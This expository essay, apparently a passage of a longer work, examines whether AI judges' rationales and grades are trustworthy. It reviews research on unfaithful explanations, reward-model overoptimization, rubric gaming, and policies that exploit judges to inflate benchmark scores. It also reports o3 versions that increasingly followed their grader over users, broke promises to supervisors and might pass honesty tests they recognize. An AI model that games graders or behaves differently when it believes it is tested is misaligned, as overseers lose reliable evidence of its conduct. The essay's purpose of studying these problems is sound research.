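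They call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone. A judge can learn to rely on labels and emoji simply because they often appear with the better answer.

### Changing the labels and watching the reasons

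Researchers can test what caused a verdict by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. In one test, the labels dated one story to 2025 and the other to 1950. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

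The opposite also happened on factual questions, where Qwen3-235B mentioned labels about the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only three points. With 100 pairs, that shift could easily be chance. A reader relying on the explanations would have suspected the wrong judge of bias. However, these were older models, and the prompt put the choice before the reason. The explanations could not have caused the verdicts, so the results don't show how faithful a judge's explanations are when it reasons first.

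*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels can change an explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels. They showed no labels, attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software, swapped those attributions, or added a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

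With the ordinary prompt, reversed labels hardly moved the verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured, but the explanations changed considerably even when the verdict didn't. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 25 to 43% of these explanations used language that fitted the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three models. The empty badge affected these two models about as much as a real label did. If a judge would have reached the same verdict without the label, an explanation that echoes the label cites something that didn't affect the verdict.

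Tapwal and colleagues put the average change in the explanations at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula. The figure may instead be another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that they tested only summaries, gave no confidence intervals and didn't repeat their runs. They also call stability under irrelevant labels "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a reliable explanation. For example, a judge that always wrote "B is clearer" would give stable explanations regardless of why it chose B.

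Judges changed their verdicts less often when they had to commit to evidence first. These judges wrote notes with quoted passages and then scored the summaries using only those notes. The researchers showed the judges reversed labels and then revealed the correct ones. Judges with the ordinary prompt changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, compared with 5 to 22% for judges with fixed notes. Part of the difference comes from ties, because the judges with fixed notes correctly called most of the equal pairs a tie, which left them with few preferences to reverse.

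### Measuring whether a step mattered

When a judge reasons before its verdict, researchers can test the reasoning more directly. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small models at each step of a mathematics solution and had them finish it 50 times from there. They compared the results before and after each step to measure how much it changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one solution, a remark about a possible error in the problem's setup did not change that chance, but a later, very similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%.

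Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions changed the chance of success by more than ten points, and judges that read the text were poor at identifying those steps. But a step with no measured effect can still be necessary, because if the model was already certain to write it, writing it doesn't change the chance of success.

The same method would work for graders. If a judge has a 50% chance of choosing B before it mentions A's repealed statute and a 90% chance afterwards, the statute mattered. If the chance was already 97% before it wrote anything, the rationale made little difference. Du and colleagues came close to this in an experiment where a model decided whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. Normally, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered, but only 15% did when the prompt suggested a verdict.

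Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models that withhold their reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI billed them for an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but never released the text. It provided only short summaries, which were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts. The analysis that users see comes after this hidden reasoning and may not describe it accurately.

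Human graders might not pass such tests either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, suggest that tutors who mark essays often choose supporting quotations after deciding on the mark. They tried to reconstruct marks from the tutors' annotations and found that removing the quotations made little difference. But this result is partly due to their formula, which gives a criterion the same value whether the tutor cited one passage or five. Wilson and Schooler's jam study is better evidence, because it suggests that students' ordinary ratings depended on something their written reasons left out.

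### When fluent reasoning misleads a judge

People or models who rely on a rationale have to decide whether it supports the verdict, and fluent writing makes this harder. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had AI judges grade short factual answers with or without the reasoning of the model that wrote them. In one set, where 23% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 33%.

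Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 76% to 84% on the same set, apparently because it found mistakes in the reasoning. On another set, it became too strict and fell from 85% to 78%. In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% even though the answers hadn't changed. None of the judges had to write their own reasoning first, and doing so might have protected them.

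Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on questions about images such as charts and medical scans. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the average rejection rate fell from 42% to 30%, but the rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23% to 13%. The judges became more likely to accept any answer, but not clearly worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

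Without explanations, the judges accepted 77% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.3. With explanations, they accepted 87% and 70%, and the factor fell to about 1.2. Acceptance was weak evidence in both cases, but rejection was somewhat stronger evidence that an answer was wrong with explanations than without them.

The explanation had this effect only when it fit the answer. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions.

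A judge's rationale can mislead readers in the same way. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators found that rationales for wrong verdicts fitted those verdicts as well as rationales for correct ones did. More thorough reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. When Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an expert's description of how to analyse a case, law students' ratings of how comprehensive its analysis was rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But it predicted 17 of 22 rulings correctly, down from 18 and no better than always predicting a violation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes the more useful test of whether reading a justification moves people towards or away from the correct verdict.

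### Does a faithful explanation justify the verdict?

Suppose a rationale is completely faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it still describes only the model. They are writing about scientific models, but their argument can be put in general terms:

1. To test whether a model is reliable, people compare its outputs with real outcomes.
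2. To test whether an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Two models can produce identical outputs by different methods, so their faithful explanations will differ.
4. Both models can then pass both tests, even if only one of them works the way the world does.
5. So passing both tests doesn't show that an explanation is true of the world.

In one of their examples, neural networks learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the left and right markers on the images. These markers predicted infection only because the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations highlighted the markers in the same way as real signs of disease in the lungs, so a reader needed some knowledge of radiology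 to tell them apart.

The argument is right about graders' stated reasons. If a judge truthfully reports that it preferred B because B was shorter, Ruth learns why the judge preferred B, but not whether being shorter makes B better. But Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, so their argument doesn't count against trusting a verdict on the basis of the judge's track record.

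The gap they describe is also easier to close for many grades than for scientific discoveries. Scientists often use a model because they don't yet know how something works. Ruth already knows that relying on a repealed statute is a fault in a legal memo. If she confirms the rationale's claim that A relies on one, she can understand one way in which A is worse. This is harder for stories or research proposals, where people disagree about what counts as a merit.

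A faithful rationale can also reveal a reason to doubt the verdict. Explanations of how the X-ray networks worked gave reason to expect problems at other hospitals. Similarly, if the judge's rationale cites B's shortness, Ruth has reason to doubt the judge whenever the shorter memo leaves something out.

### Checking the reasons on their merits

A rationale can be useful even if it had no effect on the verdict, because Ruth can check the point about the repealed statute without knowing why the judge chose B. Courts similarly assess lawyers' arguments without asking whether the lawyers believe them. If the point is correct, Ruth has a reason that concerns the memos themselves, and an internalist would accept it even if the judge was unreliable.

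This works only if the rationale is specific enough to check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives credit only to rationales that identify a substantive difference between two answers. "A is more complete" doesn't qualify, nor does a remark about formatting.

Even specific and true reasons may not support the overall verdict. A judge that has chosen B can list three real faults in A and leave out a worse one in B, and Ruth will find every statement correct. Such omissions are hard to catch. *Judging the Justification* (2026) planted flaws in rationales to test an automatic scoring method, and the method's combined score was worse at detecting missing key issues than at detecting invented evidence or a reversed verdict.

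*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a similar problem in explanations of why a system had denied a request on several grounds. AI judges rated 84 to 89% of the explanations as giving correct reasons. But these ratings barely distinguished explanations that told people enough to get the request approved from those that didn't, with an area under the curve of 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers asked directly whether changing the named facts would change the outcome, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97. So Ruth should also ask whether B would still be better if A cited the right statute.

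By checking the reasons, Ruth learns more about the memos than about the judge. If the statute really has been repealed but the judge would have chosen B anyway, she has learned something about A but has no reason to expect the judge to notice the next repealed statute. This matters most to a company that grades a million answers, because it can check only a small sample of the rationales and has to rely on the judge for the rest.

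## Does a grade stay good evidence once a model is trained to raise it?

A company that grades a million answers often uses the grades to train the model that wrote them. As training changes the model's answers, the grader's earlier test results may no longer show how accurately it grades them.

Suppose testers find that a grader passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The table shows what happens when three models each write 1,000 answers.

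| The model's answers | Good answers that pass | Bad answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are good | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| A tenth are good | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| A tenth are good, and training has found bad answers that pass 60% of the time | 95 | 540 | 15% |

The fall from 95% to 68% happens because the second model writes fewer good answers, not because of training. A pass still multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With the third model, a pass multiplies those odds by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The third model writes no more good answers than the second, but its developers would think they were making progress because its pass rate is 64% instead of 14%.

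Training usually improves some answers as well. Suppose training tripled the share of good answers to 30%, and bad answers passed 60% of the time. Then 40% of the passing answers would be good. This model would be better than the second one in the table, but a pass would be weaker evidence that any particular answer was good.

The experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) came close to the third row. Researchers trained policies on the verdicts of AI judges, in 12 combinations of judge and policy. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where the researchers recorded this, but accuracy on new questions never rose by more than four points on average, and the researchers could not distinguish any of the gains from chance. When they rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead of accepted ones, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it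 had room to improve. The smaller policy gained little even then, so the judges may not explain its lack of progress.

### Why training finds the grader's mistakes

A grader overrates some answers and underrates others. In a random sample these mistakes partly cancel out, but picking the highest scores favours the answers that the grader overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which a score is the answer's quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. To estimate how far an answer's quality is above average, multiply the amount by which its score is above average by

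V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this effect alone can't make quality fall.

Quality can fall when the policy starts writing answers unlike any in the grader's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data, so the grader learned to reward length. Training then makes answers longer, some far beyond the point where extra length helps. Wang, Tian and colleagues add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a grader can give the same score to very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. The policy then has no incentive to write the valid proof, which is harder.

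Suppose Ruth learns that a person wrote answer B, but answer A came from a model trained to score highly on the reward model she is using. This is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the scores as evidence, because the reward model's track record comes from ordinary answers. How much confidence she should lose depends on how far the training went.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and his co-authors measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against the smaller models' scores. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the reference model's scores rose and then fell. The researchers call this overoptimization.

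They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy's probabilities for different responses move away from the original ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in the reference model's score. When a system keeps only the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues found that

R = d × (α − β × d).

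For reinforcement learning, they found that

R = d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data. Roughly, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values. Keeping the best of 16 answers gives a d of 1.35 and a gain of 0.90. The gain reaches its maximum of 1.00 at d = α / (2β) = 2, or about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers it is down to 0.66, although the grader's own score for the chosen answer is higher than ever. (The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).)

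Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. A larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a grader.

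Their experiment measures only how far a grader's scores drift from the labels it learned from, and those labels were correct by definition. When the labels come from people who share a mistake, as the law professors may have with handwriting, the model can also learn to exploit that mistake.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

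How far optimization can usefully go also depends on how much data the grader learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, under simplified assumptions, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the grader's training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization doesn't raise this limit, though extra data still raises it slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

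In their experiments over that range, the best achievable quality closely followed the predicted curve. But a large reward model again supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### Judges that did well on the test and badly in training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design to compare verdict-only and reasoning judges. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. They trained the verdict-only judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the scores alone. They trained the main reasoning judges first on the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then with reinforcement learning.

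The researchers used each judge to train three small policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to new prompts.

Every policy trained on a verdict-only judge ended in severe reward hacking, earning high rewards without doing the task well. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained on, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger verdict-only judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but no judge prevented the fall.

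Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict this. The table shows agreement with the reference judge (Krippendorff's alpha) alongside what happened to the policies.

| Training judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14 billion parameters | 0.878 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.859 | High |
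| Reasoning, 8 billion | 0.893 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Low |

The 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained on it did far worse. Another version of the 14-billion judge used rubrics, which the reference judge wrote for each prompt, both when learning to grade and when grading the policies. It had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

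A judge's reasoning wasn't enough on its own for the model trained against it to earn high scores from the reference judge. The judge in the last row also reasoned before its verdict, but it had never been trained on the reference judge's reasoning. Its agreement was almost the same as the 4-billion judge's, yet the model trained against it scored low. Longer reasoning also helped. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its score led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well on average as the 8-billion judge in the table, which wrote nearly 1,000.

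Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write text that exploited weaknesses in AI judges instead of doing what users asked. The reference judge gave this text high scores. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the pattern didn't stop it.

The same policy also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compared its answers with those of a baseline model. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind o3 (92.4%). Anyone who trusted the ranking would have concluded that a small model had become one of the best creative writers. A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, again by exploiting the judge.

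The reference judge's high scores therefore don't show that the reasoning judges trained better policies. A plausible explanation for the scores is that a judge that learns another judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so text that exploits one exploits both. This would also explain why the judge in the last row of the table led to low scores from the reference judge. It wouldn't explain the success against GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses for other reasons.

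The policies based on the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so this degree of success isn't inevitable. The judges were 2025 models, and newer ones might reject the same text. But the policy that exploited GPT-4.1 was a much weaker model than GPT-4.1, and training against a newer judge could uncover other weaknesses.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gives some reason to prefer better judges. Across its 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14. Judge hacking occurred even though the judges were at least as capable as the policies.

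### Looking for weaknesses in advance

Researchers can write answers designed to expose a grader's weaknesses before training does. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a stress test from 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one with a planted flaw, such as made-up authority, missing reasoning or an answer to a slightly different question. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added the flaws while keeping the length and structure nearly the same.

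Eight reward models compared pairs of good and flawed answers and, on average, preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but results were much worse for particular flaws. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. It systematically rewarded overconfidence, so a policy trained on it would probably learn to drop caveats. Size alone didn't ensure a higher average, since the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored below one with 3 billion and one with 8 billion.

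The researchers also found a way to make a reward model less sensitive to known flaws without retraining it. This raised the share of correct preferences by 21 points on average for the flaws they targeted, but hardly changed it for other flaws. Stress tests therefore provide better evidence against a grader than for using it in training, because a policy can discover flaws that nobody thought to test.

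Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic claim about image generation in *RationalRewards*. They trained a grader to write a critique of each image before scoring it on qualities such as faithfulness to the request. When they trained an image generator on ordinary scores, the scores kept rising as the images became visibly worse. With the critique-writing grader, scores and image quality rose together. They argue that requiring a grader to justify a score first makes undeserved high scores harder to produce.

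Liu, Yu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this explanation, because their judges also wrote reasoning first and the policies still learned to exploit them. Those policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, so a shorter run would have looked safe. The image grader also scored several qualities separately, which may have helped regardless of the written critique. Its results are encouraging for image generation, but they don't show that written reasons protect graders in general.

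### When the model takes the grader into account

Training makes whatever scored well more common, so a policy can learn to write overlong answers without representing the grader. A more capable model may instead work out what the grader rewards and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

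They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another, such as double quotation marks. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. A version that follows its grader should use the rewarded style in both copies, and one that follows users should use the style they prefer. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

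The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

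If someone tested the late version for honesty and it recognized the test, it might well pass. The grade could even be correct, because the model did keep its promise, but that wouldn't show that it keeps promises in general. A holistic grade can thus be accurate for one answer and still be weak evidence of what the model will do when it expects a different grader, or none.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Switching the grader's preferred style changed the original model's use of that style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. In a second pair of models, based on Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15 points.

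There are still reasons for caution about the o3 results. They come from one training run, mostly from short programming tasks, and from intermediate versions of the model, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, but every version read the same kinds of documents, so this would not easily explain why the effect grew over the run.

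### Getting the evidence back

Stopping training early keeps the policy's answers closer to those in the grader's test set. A common alternative is to penalise KL divergence in the reward, which Gao and colleagues found had the same effect on the reference model's scores as stopping early. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the grader.

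Neither early stopping nor a KL penalty is enough by itself. The training grader's scores can't show when to stop, because they keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Stopping early limits the damage, but it doesn't show which passing answers are good. A KL penalty failed to prevent reward hacking in the experiments with verdict-only judges.

A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, can supply some of the missing information. In the first table, only 15% of the third model's passing answers were good. If a held-out grader passes 95% of those good answers and only 5% of the bad ones, 77% of the answers that pass both graders will be good. If it passes 95% of the bad ones because it has the same weakness as the first grader, the figure stays at 15%.

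The second grader therefore needs to make different mistakes from the first, and using a different model doesn't guarantee that. Liu and colleagues' reference judge was not used to train the policies, but the reasoning judges had learned from it. A held-out grader also becomes less useful each time developers use its scores to choose between versions of a policy, because they also select for its mistakes.

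Where answers can be checked exactly, developers can compare a grader's scores with the number of correct answers instead of asking for a second judgement. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a small policy on competition mathematics using a reward model's scores, and separately tracks how many final answers are correct. If the scores rise and the number of correct answers doesn't, the scores have stopped measuring progress.

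For essays and other work without an answer key, the best check is to have people grade a fresh sample of the trained policy's own answers. The sample should include answers that passed, since people will rely on those. A small sample can reveal a severe problem. If developers expect 68% of passing answers to be good but only 15% are, a sample of 20 passing answers will contain about three good ones instead of the expected 14. Detecting a smaller decline takes a larger sample, because even with 100 answers the standard error around 68% is nearly five percentage points.

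Developers can also use fresh human judgements to retrain the grader. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds

β × d × log k

to the final quality. Four rounds add 1.39 × β × d, and going from four to eight adds only another 0.69 × β × d. Retraining does nothing about the ordinary random error that makes high scores overstate quality. Once human grades have gone into retraining, developers also need a new sample to test the result.

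Training can also exploit the weaknesses of human graders. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people who grade the fresh sample therefore need the time and means to test an answer, for example by running its code or looking up the statute it cites.

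## Do rubrics supply the missing reasons?

A rubric can require the grader to look up cited statutes every time. Suppose Ruth's company lists five things that a good legal memo must do, one of which is to cite only statutes still in force, and has an AI judge check each memo against the list. If memo A fails that item, Ruth can see why it lost points, look up the statute, and object if the judge was wrong. If she had only a score of 2.1, she would have no stated reason to check or dispute. A lawyer who thinks the list leaves out something important can also say so before the judge grades any memos.

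Rubrics also avoid one problem with written rationales, which can include reasons that played no part in the verdict. When software adds up the judge's yes-or-no answers, those answers determine the grade. But the judge may still have reached each answer for a bad reason, so Ruth has several small unexplained judgements instead of one large one, though the small ones are usually easier to check.

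### Adding up the criteria

Suppose a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to w_k, and let c_j be 1 if an answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted-sum version in *Rubrics as Rewards* is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

In the holistic variant, the judge instead sees the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

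The weighted sum makes the trade-offs between criteria visible, but it also lets points on some criteria make up for failure on any other. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the rubric gives a weight of 4 to the correct dose and 2 each to mentioning side effects, storage, missed doses and when to call a doctor.

| Answer | Dose | Mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
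| Right dose, two mentions | 4 | 4 | 8/12 |
| Wrong dose, four mentions | 0 | 8 | 8/12 |

The two answers tie, though the second could harm the child. Any weight above 4 for the dose would break the tie, and a weight above 8 would ensure that no number of mentions could make up for a wrong dose. But the weight would have to rise whenever somebody added more "mentions" items.

Training makes this problem worse because some points are much easier to earn than others. If a policy gets the dose right half the time, raising that to 60% earns an average of 0.4 more points out of 12, while adding one sentence about storage earns 2.

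### Gains from training on rubrics

Much of the evidence for rubrics comes from HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. An answer earns points for the criteria it meets and loses points for specified faults, and its score is the total divided by the points available. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that a small model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings a judge gave without rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test scored without a rubric, the gain was 7%.

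These gains came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, so they are better evidence for giving a holistic judge a list of criteria than for adding up separate verdicts. Part of the benefit came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. A further experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, separates the effect of the reference answers from that of the rubrics.

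| What the training judge saw besides the question and the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained by the best method, which fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do much better when given a correct answer. The rubric added about four more points. A rubric written without the reference did as well as the reference alone, which is useful when no correct answer is available.

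*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers used one large model to choose between pairs of responses, with or without a checklist for each instruction, and trained a smaller model on the choices. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, the smaller model's score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklists and fell to 76.1 without them. Small programs helped check items such as whether a required word appeared, so the large model's judgements don't account for all of the gain.

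Checklists improved results on all five benchmarks in the study, while a leading reward model, Skywork, improved some and worsened others. But Skywork produced the higher score on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2), where an AI judge picks the answer it prefers overall. It also predicted the preferred response more accurately on RewardBench (90% against 81% on the difficult chat comparisons). Checklists seem most useful when the user asks for several specific things, perhaps because a single overall score makes it easy to overlook one of them.

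More recent gains on HealthBench are larger. Xia, Xu and Shi reported in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026) that ordinary weighted-sum training raised the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 34.6 to a peak of 55.2. Scores from different papers aren't comparable, since another team measured the same untrained model at 26.1. Training on medical rubrics also closely resembles the test, because HealthBench itself grades answers with medical rubrics.

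### Higher rubric scores, worse answers?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, tests whether the gains hold up under a different kind of grading. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the weighted sum as the reward. The training judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions.

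The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse than the original.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
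| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Items that required including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid, because a doctor can list the facts an answer should include but can't foresee every way it might mislead. Clinical checklists that gave a point for each question asked had a similar fault.

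The trained model also made more false claims, apparently because it made more claims of every kind. Across versions of its answers to the same question, those that met more of the "present" items tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but not a larger share of false ones (−0.01). A patient who reads the whole answer will still come across more mistakes.

The reference was itself a panel of AI judges, so the experiment shows that the two grading methods disagree but not which is right. The comparison was also less neutral than "without the rubric" suggests, because the judges still had to score the five qualities in the table before giving an overall grade. They were also told to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That advice is sensible, but it marks down the very kind of answer this training produces, so the panel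 was in effect using a short, general rubric instead of a long, specific one.

The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench and found a much weaker conflict. With the original rubrics, both methods gave a clear winner on 432 questions. On 70% of those, the rubrics favoured the trained model while the general grading favoured the original model. On HealthBench this happened on 33%, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, which fits the proposed explanation, but its questions and rubrics also differ in other ways.

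Weak judges can also credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medical training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

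Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern on the hardest part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score on the same criteria peaked at 31% and then fell. They reduced the damage by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1, and on a set of science questions from 50.4 to 57.4. Dropout makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

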